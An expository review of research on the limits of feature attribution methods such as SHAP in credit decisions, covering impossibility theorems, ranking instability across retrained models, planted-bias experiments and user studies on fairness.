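An applicant who reads that low savings raised her predicted risk will probably conclude that saving a little more would lower it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a wide range of models, an attribution does not support such conclusions.

The proof covers every attribution method that has two properties, adding up and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Interventional SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which averages the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the applicant. Conditional SHAP lacks this kind of linearity when features are correlated, because it can assign a nonzero attribution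 to a feature the model ignores. The proof therefore does not directly cover it.

The theorem also requires the class of possible models to include ones that behave in the ways being tested near the applicant and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models do not, and for them SHAP does reveal how the prediction responds to each feature. Some of the baseline data must also lie outside the range of values in question, but the features do not have to be correlated.

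An example with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose two models predict default risk from savings alone, and both predict 20% for an applicant whose savings are at the 50th percentile. Between the 40th and 60th percentiles, the "falling" model's predictions drop from 25% to 15%, while the "rising" model's predictions climb from 15% to 25%. If each model predicts 7.5% on average for everyone outside that range, its overall average is 10%, so her savings get an attribution of +10 points under both models. Yet saving a little more would lower her predicted risk under the falling model and raise it under the rising one.

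The attribution can also change while the model's behaviour near her stays fixed. Savings' attribution would be zero if the falling model predicted 20% on average for people outside the range, and −10 if it predicted 32.5%.

Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct a model that behaves in any chosen way near the applicant while a feature receives any chosen attribution. The model depends only on that feature. Because the attribution method is linear and its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, the feature's attribution must equal that difference. Changing the predictions for distant applicants can move the average, and therefore the attribution, to any value.

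Suppose someone has to decide from the attribution whether a model is falling or rising near an applicant. We can score their rule by its success rate on falling models and its success rate on rising models, taking the worst case in each group. Someone who tosses a coin scores 50% on both. Someone who always answers "falling" scores 100% and 0%. Statisticians call the two rates specificity and sensitivity, and the theorem is that for any rule that uses only the attribution,

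$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

In this sense, a user of SHAP can do no better than guessing. This is a worst-case result, so a rule could still work well on the models that lenders train, but Bilodeau and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would. For a simple family of curves, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that, given a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models.

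They also ran experiments on eight datasets, one of them about credit approvals. They trained ten neural networks on each, picked 20 examples, and moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range. Then they tried to infer from the attributions whether raising the feature would raise the prediction, and whether the prediction was sensitive to the feature. With SHAP and integrated gradients, the results were close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and the model's slope at the example did much better on some tasks with tabular data. The slope would not help with a single decision tree, where it is almost always zero because the predictions are constant between splits.

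The lender can answer a precise question without attributions. To find out whether another $2,000 in savings would lower an applicant's predicted risk, it can enter the higher figure and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that enough queries will reveal whether a model is sensitive to a feature, if there is a known limit on how steeply its predictions can change. SHAP can still fail under the same limit. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the prediction by more than 1%. About 20,000 evaluations would detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, but many questions from applicants involve only one or two. Running the model again shows how its prediction changes, but not whether the applicant's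 actual chance of default would change.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, found a similar limit for decision trees. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other people that was still possible given the applicant's own prediction. Interventional SHAP does not meet even this weak requirement for trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on predictions for real or artificial people who match her exactly on at least one feature. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite sample of other people in tiny regions that contain no such matches, and then predict anything for them. A tree of limited depth can make only a limited number of different predictions, and SHAP becomes informative. The result assumes continuous features. In real credit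 files, many people share a value such as "two credit cards", so the argument applies less directly.

Günther and colleagues also considered a model with two features that are always equal, whose predictions are constant within each cell of a grid. When they fixed the model's average prediction at zero, SHAP was again uninformative, because its attributions depend partly on predictions for people whose two values differ, and no such people exist.

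### Equally good models with different rankings

When features are correlated, models can rely on different ones and still predict almost equally well. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) studies the Rashomon set, the set of all models of a given type whose error on the data is no higher than a chosen limit.

Suppose low income and a high debt ratio contribute equally to a default index. Let $i$ and $d$ measure them in standard deviations, with higher values meaning higher risk, and let their correlation be 0.85. The best linear model is $0.5i + 0.5d$. Two other models are nearly as good:

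- an income-heavy model, $0.6i + 0.4d$
- a debt-heavy model, $0.4i + 0.6d$

Each has a mean squared error only 0.003 higher than that of the best model, whose predictions have a variance of 0.925. If income and debt were unrelated, the extra error would be 0.02.

For an applicant with $i = d = 1.5$, both models predict 1.5. But interventional SHAP attributes 0.9 to income and 0.6 to the debt ratio under the income-heavy model, and the reverse under the debt-heavy one. Conditional attributions are closer together, at 0.77 and 0.73, but their order also reverses between the models.

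Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values. They consider three properties that a ranking might have:

- It is faithful if it puts income above the debt ratio whenever the model gives income more importance, and likewise for every other pair.
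- It is stable if it stays the same when the lender retrains the model.
- It is full if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

Caraker and colleagues call a full ranking "complete", but other researchers use that word for attributions that add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. The two meanings are easy to confuse. Caraker and colleagues say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but this is wrong because SHAP has both.

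The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and full if retraining can produce both an income-heavy and a debt-heavy model. Suppose a ranking were all three. Because it is full, it puts either income or the debt ratio first. If it puts income first, stability requires the same order for the debt-heavy model, but faithfulness to that model requires putting the debt ratio first. If it puts the debt ratio first, the income-heavy model gives the same contradiction.

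This follows almost immediately once we assume that the models disagree, and Caraker and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the step is close to a matter of definition. They also prove a harder result, that equally good models do disagree when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Swapping the features' roles in a model then gives another model with the same accuracy and the opposite ranking. Income and the debt ratio are unlikely to be exactly interchangeable in real loan records, so experiments are needed to show how often the order changes in practice.

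Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The formal version contains 305 theorems and lemmas. The main theorem needs no axioms, only the assumption that equally good models rank the features in opposite orders. Other results rely on up to 16 axioms. Some of these describe gradient-boosted trees, which are models that add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

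Lean guarantees that the results follow from these axioms, but not that the axioms describe real models well. For example, the axioms imply that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the favoured one gets 5.26 times as many tree splits as the other. In trained models, the ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth three.

### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. On each one they trained 20 gradient-boosted models with different random seeds, then looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable.

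The paper's introduction describes this as a change in the "most important feature" in 68% of datasets. But the survey counted changes anywhere in the ranking, including between two features that hardly matter. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could change order. Rankings were unstable in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and in 93% of the rest.

Caraker and colleagues regard 68% as a lower bound, because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair that is only just unstable. But chance can also raise the figure. They calculate that a pair has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable even when the true share of models that differ from the majority is only 5%, and some datasets have hundreds of pairs.

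Their most detailed example uses measurements of breast tumours. Two of the features, perimeter and area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order had a flip rate of 48%, where 50% would mean a random order. Across 50 models, 162 of the 435 pairs of features were unstable. Part of this instability came from computing the SHAP values on different patients each time, and the number fell to 102 when the researchers kept the test patients fixed.

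The random seed matters only if the training procedure uses it. When Caraker and colleagues switched off the random sampling of rows and features, all 50 models gave identical rankings. But changing the training records can have a similar effect to changing the seed. When the researchers fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80% of the patients, 45 pairs were unstable.

Their results on credit data are mixed:

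- In 32,581 loans from LendingClub, they found no unstable pairs. Applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, so the order never changed.
- In a German credit dataset, the order of job type and having a telephone had a flip rate of 40%. Neither was among the four most important features.
- In data on Taiwanese credit cards, bills from different months had correlations of up to 0.95, and some of these pairs were unstable.

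The ranking of two correlated features is unstable only if they are also similarly important, and the paper does not establish how similar they must be. For a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, one of its tables gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero.

### Proxy audits and rejection letters

Caraker and colleagues apply their theorem to fairness audits. Suppose an auditor examines one model and flags a postcode as a proxy for race if it ranks above a correlated feature, such as income bracket. If the two features have nearly equal importance on average across retrained models, the postcode will rank higher and be flagged in about half of them. Two auditors who each train their own copy of the model will therefore disagree about half the time.

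Their condition for this result is too loose. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two features' average importance, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the difference in importance from one retrained model to another. Their condition allows $\Delta$ to be larger than $\sigma$ at the usual levels of statistical significance. But by their own formula, the more important feature ranks higher in about 84% of models if $\Delta = \sigma$, and in 54% if $\Delta$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, which is much closer to chance.

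In Caraker and colleagues' example, the postcode is the third most important feature in one model and the eighth in a retrained one, while income moves up to third. They conclude that the audit's finding depends on the random seed and not on how much the model relies on the postcode. But if the rankings are faithful, the original model relies on the postcode more than the retrained one does. An auditor who wants to know about the model a lender used last year can examine that model, and the rankings of other models may be irrelevant. Caraker and colleagues accept that the theorem describes a set of models and that a fixed procedure with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking.

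Retraining matters if the audit is meant to cover the lender's training procedure or future versions of the model. An auditor who knows that an equally accurate model relies less on the postcode can also ask why the lender did not use it.

Even a stable ranking could mislead an auditor about a proxy. Suppose a linear model gives income a weight of 0.6 and the postcode variable a weight of 0.4, with both variables measured in standard deviations. Income ranks higher, but if the protected group differs from other applicants by 0.2 on income and by 1 on the postcode variable, income adds 0.12 to the gap between the groups' average predictions and the postcode variable adds 0.40.

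The paper's other main example is about adverse action notices. A lender's model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which have a correlation of about 0.85. With one random seed, income is the top reason for a rejection, so the letter cites insufficient income. With another, it cites an excessive debt-to-income ratio. The applicant's file and the lender's records are the same in both cases, but the applicant might look for extra work after one letter and pay off a card after the other.

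Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications to see how common this might be. They included five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonuses, and trained 25 models on the data. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for rejection depended on which model the lender used. It most often switched between salary and bonuses, a difference many applicants would not care much about.

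A separate simulation included income and the debt ratio themselves, with a correlation of 0.99. Their order of overall importance flipped only 8% of the time, although the paper's introduction suggests that each could come first about half the time. The situation in the notice example can happen, but these results do not show that it is common for income and debt.

If the attributions are faithful, each letter is also accurate about the model that made the decision, so both could satisfy the CFPB's commentary. The applicant might still find it arbitrary that a random seed determined which reason she got.

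### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training about 25 models with different seeds and averaging each feature's importance across them. If the difference in importance between two features is small compared with how much that difference varies from model to model, the lender reports a tie. In the notice example, the letter would list income and the debt ratio together as the main risk factors.

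This method, called DASH, gives up a full ranking in exchange for stability. The lender has to train 25 models instead of one, although it can keep making decisions with its original model. Readers of the explanation can't tell from a tie which feature the original model relied on more.

Twenty-five models are not always enough. Caraker and colleagues estimate that getting the order of two features right 95% of the time takes about

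$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, with $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ as before. If $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, 11 models are enough. For tumour perimeter and area, $\Delta$ is about 0.15 times $\sigma$, so the formula gives about 120. In their experiment, averages over 25 models still had a flip rate of 29.8% for this pair. The rate fell to zero with averages over 50 models, but they had trained only 50 in total, so this may just mean that there was only one set of 50 to choose.

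Averaging attributions without a rule for ties can also produce a meaningless order. Laberge and colleagues showed this with invented data in which two features played symmetric roles. They trained five neural networks and explained their predictions for a point where the two features had the same value. The average attributions were 4.65 and 3.90, which ranks one feature above the other. Four of the networks gave the same order, but the one that did not had the second-lowest error of the five.

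Laberge and colleagues therefore rank one feature above another only if that order holds in every model in the Rashomon set, and leave other pairs unranked. In their example, both symmetric features rank above the remaining two, but neither ranks above the other. For some types of model, including linear regression and random forests, they can check this without relying on a handful of retrained models. The result still depends on how much error they allow, since a higher limit admits more models and one model with a different order is enough to leave a pair unranked.

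In rejection letters, averaging could conflict with the rule that reasons must be factors the lender scored. If the lender's model was a lasso that dropped the debt ratio, but half of the retrained models kept it, the averaged explanation could list the debt ratio as a reason for a rejection in which it played no part. For explanations of a particular model, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting that model's SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the averaged result. This seems a better fit for rejection letters too.

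Averaging also doesn't correct for hidden confounders, because they affect the records that all 25 models learn from. In world A, every retrained model would have a weight of about −0.4 on savings, and so would their average. A tie also doesn't mean that two features have the same effect on default. Suppose a high debt ratio causes defaults, while low income predicts them only because a weak local job market leads to both low income and defaults. The two features could have equal weights in the best model, and averaging would then produce a tie, even though lowering debt ratios would prevent defaults and raising incomes would not.

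## Experiments with planted biases and with human readers

We can judge whether an explanation is correct only if we know what the model relies on, and nobody knows this in advance for a complicated credit model. Researchers therefore plant a bias. They add to the training data a signal that correlates with one answer, check that the trained model relies on it, and test whether an explanation reveals it.

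### A hospital tag on an X-ray

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment that later work responds to. They imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects knee arthritis from X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the images, and they ask whether explanations would help her find out.

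The researchers trained models on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In one case they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

To check that a model relied on the signal, the researchers took images that lacked the signal and that the model had put in another class. They added the signal and counted how often the model switched to the class associated with it. They kept models as biased if they switched more than 85% of the time. Clean models had to switch less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

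They then tested four feature attribution methods for images, which produce a heat map of the pixels that mattered. SHAP was not among them, but integrated gradients was. The researchers compared heat maps with an index of visual similarity, on which they regarded 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. For the tag, the four methods had these scores:

| Heat maps compared | A high score means | Hand X-rays | Dogs |
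|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | The method shows a tag that the user is looking for | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Biased and clean models on an untagged image | The method would not alert a user who doesn't know about the tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Biased and clean models on a tagged image | False alarms are likely | 0.51–0.68 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Clean model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | False alarms are likely | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |

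The heat maps highlighted the tag when a biased model was given a tagged image, but they often highlighted it for clean models too. With the dog photographs, the clean models' maps resembled the tag about as closely as the biased models' maps did. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a model that ignored it. All four methods had more trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

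The evidence on unknown tags is less clear. For hands and dogs, three of the four methods produced different maps for the biased and clean models on untagged images, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.42, which is weak on the researchers' scale. However, the engineer has no clean model for comparison, and a heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method that measures how much a model relies on concepts the user chooses, and another that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. Both could help detect the model's reliance on the tag and the stripes, but only if the user already knew which concept to test or which images to inspect.

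In a second experiment, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed model was ready to use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals. Without explanations, the median rating for a biased model was 4. Among unwarned participants, each kind of explanation lowered the median to 3, so they became more hesitant but did not reject the model. Among warned participants, the median fell to 2 with the concept method and stayed at 3 with the other two.

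### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about planted signals than these results suggest. They replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. For each signal (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 biased and 100 clean models to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a biased or a clean model. They then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

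| Type of explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

With the 3D shapes, heat maps revealed the bias at least 98% of the time, even for images that did not contain the signal and belonged to classes in which it had never been planted. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would alert a human reader to the bias.

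The paper describes the signals as unknown, but the classifier was trained on 140 models labelled as biased or clean with respect to that same signal. An auditor could do this for a lender only by training many models with and without the bias, which requires knowing what the bias is. The two papers are therefore compatible. The heat maps contain information about the bias, but a person who doesn't know what to look for will probably miss it.

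Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity index. In a simple test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the correct map, while perfect heat maps scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two random images would score close to zero, so the two teams presumably calculated the index differently. The comparisons between rows in the first table are probably more reliable than labels such as "weak" and "high".

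### From images to tables

Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and state that their findings may not apply to other kinds of data. Unlike pixels, the inputs in credit data have names, so an auditor who sees "postcode" high in a list of attributions may immediately suspect a proxy for race. The tag resembles a single suspicious column like postcode, while the blurred background is more like a bias spread thinly over many ordinary columns, such as savings, debts and length of employment. This is only an analogy, but if it holds, attributions will be least helpful for biases spread over many columns. The false alarm rates probably don't apply to credit models at all, because lenders mostly explain their models with SHAP rather than image heat maps.

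*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) planted proxies in a table of census data by adding a column whose correlation with the protected characteristic ranged from 0 to 1. It also planted other kinds of bias, and found that a measure designed for each kind could detect it. These were statistical measures of bias in the data, so the experiment shows that planted proxies can be detected in tables, but not whether feature attributions would detect them.

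*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) measured how much the SHAP values and ranks of age and race changed when columns such as age were represented differently, for example by grouping values into ranges. It used census records, including 46,144 from Virginia, and did not plant a bias. As the title indicates, the explanations are sensitive to such choices. An auditor who finds age low in a ranking may be seeing an effect of how ages were grouped.

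*FairLint-DL* (2026), which describes a tool for programmers, gives an example of a disparity that an audit based only on attributions could miss. It trained a neural network on Adult, a set of US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Race, one of the inputs, had an average SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the rate of favourable predictions for one racial group was 0.564 times the rate for the other. *FairLint-DL* takes this as a sign of proxy discrimination. These results do suggest that most of the gap comes through other features, but whether that is discrimination depends on what those features are and why they differ between the groups.

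Averaging attributions over all applicants also understates a feature that matters mainly to a small group. Suppose a tenth of applicants belong to a minority, and a model adds 10 points to the predicted risk of each of them for that reason alone. Interventional SHAP attributes +9 points to membership for each member and −1 for everyone else. The mean absolute attribution is 1.8 points, which looks minor in a chart of overall importance.

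### Decisions that change when protected features change

An auditor who can run the model can test whether a feature affected a decision without planting a bias. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) resets a job applicant's protected features to a common baseline, which it describes as that of the privileged groups, and scores the applicant again. If the decision changes, it counts as a flip.

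Barach used two real datasets in place of hiring records. In Adult, a high income stood in for getting through to the next round, and COMPAS is a set of records on criminal defendants. Barach trained the scoring models himself. The Adult model was a logistic regression that used sex, race and whether the person was over 40, along with education, working hours and type of employer.

On Adult, 8.0% of the 14,653 test decisions were flips. Barach compared several methods of finding them by the probability that each ranks a random flip above a random decision that did not flip, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

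| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Change in the applicant's score after the reset | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the cutoff | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected features' share of total attribution size | 0.265 |

The attribution measure was worse than guessing because it doesn't account for how close an applicant is to the cutoff. Suppose every applicant starts with 40 points and needs 50 to be approved. One applicant loses 8 points for protected features and 2 for everything else, ending with 30. Protected features make up 80% of her total attribution, but without them she would have 38 points and still be rejected. Another applicant loses 4 points for protected features and gains 12 for everything else, ending with 48. Protected features make up 25% of her total attribution, but without them she would have 52 points and be approved.

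This is a good reason not to rank decisions by the share of attribution, but a weaker argument against attributions in general, because the best method in the table, the change in the score, can itself be computed from attributions. In a linear model with the reset values as the baseline, the SHAP values of the protected features sum to exactly that change. The method's 0.963 is less impressive than it looks because Barach defined a flip by the same reset, and closeness to the cutoff scored 0.883 without using any information about protected features.

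Only 0.90% of decisions were rejections that the reset would have reversed. The other flips, 7.1% of decisions, must therefore have been acceptances that the reset would have turned into rejections, which is hard to reconcile with a baseline that is supposed to be privileged. When Barach switched every flip to its new outcome, the adverse impact ratio for women rose from 0.078 to 0.449. The rates he reports imply that men's success rate fell from about 18% to 8% while women's rose from about 1.4% to 3.6%, which means that much of the improvement in the ratio came from rejecting more men.

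The ratio was still well below the 0.8 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb in employment. Barach attributes this to education and working hours, which also carry information about sex and race but which the audit treated as merit. The method detects the influence only of features already listed as protected. A lender's model usually has no race or sex column to reset, so someone would have to decide which of its permitted features are proxies.

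### Whether people notice a proxy

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people make that judgement. They used about 14,000 loans from Prosper, a website for small loans, that borrowers had either repaid or been late on. The records didn't include gender, so the researchers invented one for each borrower, such that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women had repaid. For some of the models, they also invented a university for each borrower, and some of these universities were women's colleges.

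The researchers trained logistic regressions on the results. One version was directly biased because gender was an input. In the other, the university was a proxy for gender.

The researchers recruited 369 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid survey work, and analysed the answers of 350. Each participant saw ten applicants with the model's predictions and decided whether each would repay on time. In every set of ten, the model predicted repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. About 60% of participants also saw an explanation, a bar chart of how much each feature counted for or against the applicant. There were six conditions. Participants saw either the applicants' gender or their university, with or without explanations, and those who saw university also differed in what the researchers told them later.

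Before the researchers told anyone about the bias, adding explanations had these effects. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Outcome | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| Share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model | +33 points* | −3 points |
| Acceptance rate for women | −13 points* | −7 points* |
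| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | −0.13* | −0.10* |

Explanations helped people notice the bias when the chart had a bar for gender, but not when it had a bar for university. In both cases, the explanations made people's decisions less fair. Participants seem to have used the charts to justify the predictions. Some wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college, while participants who saw no explanations relied more on their own impressions of the colleges.

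Explanations also made the decisions slightly more accurate, by 4 points with gender and 2 with university. But the researchers had built the data so that women were less likely to repay, and they measured accuracy against that data, so decisions that followed the bias counted as accurate. Participants could not tell from a bar chart whether the link between gender and repayment existed among real borrowers or had been made up by the researchers.

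After the first ten applicants, all participants learned that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some of those who saw applicants' universities got a chart showing which universities were associated with which gender. The others got only a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies. All participants then judged ten more applicants.

Among people who saw explanations, the college chart had a larger effect than the general warning. Their rating of the model's fairness fell by 0.66 with the chart and by 0.43 with the warning. The ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates rose by 0.16 with the chart and by 0.10 with the warning. Among people who saw no explanations, the chart still lowered fairness ratings, but their decisions did not change significantly.

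Goyal and colleagues also compared people who had both explanations and information about proxies with people who had neither. Those with both were more likely to recognise the bias, but their decisions were not significantly fairer (a change of +0.03 in the ratio), which weakens the case for lenders giving staff both. The information about proxies mostly undid the harm from the explanations. Even that effect is uncertain, because every participant had answered a survey question about gender fairness before the second round, and the question alone may have made some of them more careful.

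The participants were not loan officers, who might know more about colleges and have more reason to worry about discrimination. Loan officers might also trust the model less than the participant who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

### Other user studies and the claims made for explanations

In an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019, *Explaining Models*) showed four styles of explanation to more than 160 online workers. Some styles were better at exposing unfairness in a model as a whole, and others at exposing unfair differences between individual cases. The workers' existing views about algorithmic fairness also affected their reactions.

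That study was about people's judgements of fairness, which may not match what they do. Goyal and colleagues describe two later studies that also looked at decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues found that people overrode the model more often when explanations highlighted protected features, even when overriding it made the outcome less fair. In Wang and colleagues' study of bids for rental housing, participants made less fair decisions after seeing explanations, and continued to do so when they no longer had the model's help.

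*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) examines how background differences between groups affect whether people see a system as fair. Participants consider a hospital's cancer prediction system and are told that a model trained only on patients of "Race A" is 88% accurate, while one trained only on patients of "Race B" is 78% accurate. Such a gap could come from the disease itself or from poorer medical records for one group, and a reasonable person might judge the two cases differently.

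Claims about the benefits of explanations often go further than this evidence. For example, *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes that explainable AI "strongly supports" fairness. One of its examples is a study that used LIME to show that models predicting reoffending by young people relied largely on facts about a person that don't change. The researchers could recognise this as a problem because they already had a view about which features were suspect.

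Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, examined 175 articles and sorted their claims into seven types:

- Explanations help achieve fairness in general.
- They let people report whether a model meets a formal fairness criterion.
- They let people analyse where unfairness comes from.
- They let people reduce it.
- They inform people's judgements about fairness.
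- They make people see a system as fairer.
- They let people put their own ideas of fairness into practice.

Deck and colleagues found that many of these claims were vague, had no clear moral basis or did not match what the methods can do. They point out that an auditor can check many formal fairness criteria without any explanation, by comparing error rates between groups. A completely transparent model can still be unfair. They recommend that anyone who makes such a claim name the method, the kind of fairness, how the method leads to it, and who benefits.

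The survey reviews claims about explanations, so it doesn't measure how often they help, but its categories are useful for interpreting the Prosper study. In that study, explanations informed people's judgements about a direct bias but not about a proxy, and they made decisions less fair in both cases. Someone who reported only the first result could truthfully say that explanations help people recognise unfairness.

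### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Explanations can also be worse for one group than for another. For instance, the simple model that LIME fits may match the lender's predictions more often for men than for women. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) compared six explanation methods on three datasets, using this rate of agreement, called fidelity, and other measures such as stability. Gaps between groups were more likely with complex, non-linear models, and SHAP and integrated gradients were among the methods more likely to have them.

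In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used data on 20,000 simulated people to study why explanation fidelity differs between groups. They used LIME to explain logistic regressions and neural networks. The largest fidelity gap, about 28 percentage points, appeared with a neural network when the relationship between a feature and the outcome differed between the two groups.

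One of their simulations included a hidden confounder, a variable $C$ that affected both a recorded feature and the outcome. The researchers removed $C$ from the data before training. When $C$ strongly affected the outcome, removing it widened the neural network's fidelity gap from 0.09 to 1.55 percentage points. The gap hardly changed with logistic regression. A hidden confounder can therefore make explanations slightly less accurate for one group, but an auditor could not infer a confounder from the gap, since several other conditions also produced gaps.

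In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) focus less on fidelity, or whether an explanation matches the model, than on unequal treatment that accurate explanations can reveal. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favor of the other. Comparing their attributions could reveal this difference, which a comparison of approval rates would miss. Group membership must be an input for this to work, because otherwise the model would receive identical data for both applicants and their attributions against a common baseline would be the same.

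Popoola and Sheppard also argue that explanations produced after training can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because this kind of fairness concerns what would happen if someone's group were different, which observed data cannot determine without causal assumptions.

### Causes that are missing from the data

Because a planted tag is part of the image, researchers can add or remove it and watch the prediction change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to confirm that their models relied on the tag. Neighbourhood disinvestment is usually not an input to a credit model, so researchers cannot test for its influence in the same way.

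In worlds A and B, for example, the lender's records have the same distribution whether savings prevent default or only share a cause with it. If researchers repeated the experiment of Cardozo and colleagues with 100 models from each world, the two sets of models would differ only by chance, so no classifier could use their explanations to identify a model's world with better than 50% accuracy.

Researchers can simulate a hidden confounder, as Mhasawade and colleagues did, and compare each feature's attribution with its true effect. But they know the true effects only because they chose them when they wrote the simulation.

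Some methods use outside knowledge to look for structural bias. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, demonstrate one on examples from a German credit dataset. It uses background knowledge to identify unjustified proxies, and a mapping to match people in different groups who have the same "aptitude", a quality that is relevant to the task and independent of group. For a loan, this would presumably be something like the ability to repay. An analyst who could match applicants this way would already know a good deal about how disadvantage had affected their savings and debts.

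Even with the hospital tag, the explanation did not show that the model was wrong to rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues note that deciding a signal is spurious takes expertise in the subject. Doctors know that a tag has nothing to do with a child's bones. To make the same judgement about savings, someone would need evidence about what happens to borrowers when their savings change.

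## Other ways of explaining a model

Knowledge about causes has to come from outside the model, but some methods help an expert see where that knowledge is needed. The best-known example comes from medicine.

### Models that people can read

A generalised additive model has a separate curve for each feature and adds up their heights:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of the outcome, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $g$ converts probabilities to a scale on which contributions add up, usually log odds. Each curve $f_j$ averages zero over the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

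On this scale, a feature's interventional SHAP value is the height of its curve at the applicant's value. The whole curve also shows whether it rises or falls there, which would distinguish the "rising" and "falling" models that gave an applicant's savings the same attribution.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. On one dataset, a neural network ranked a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

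The project also tested a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

When the researchers asked the project's doctors about this pattern, the doctors thought it was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) noted in a later talk that patients with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

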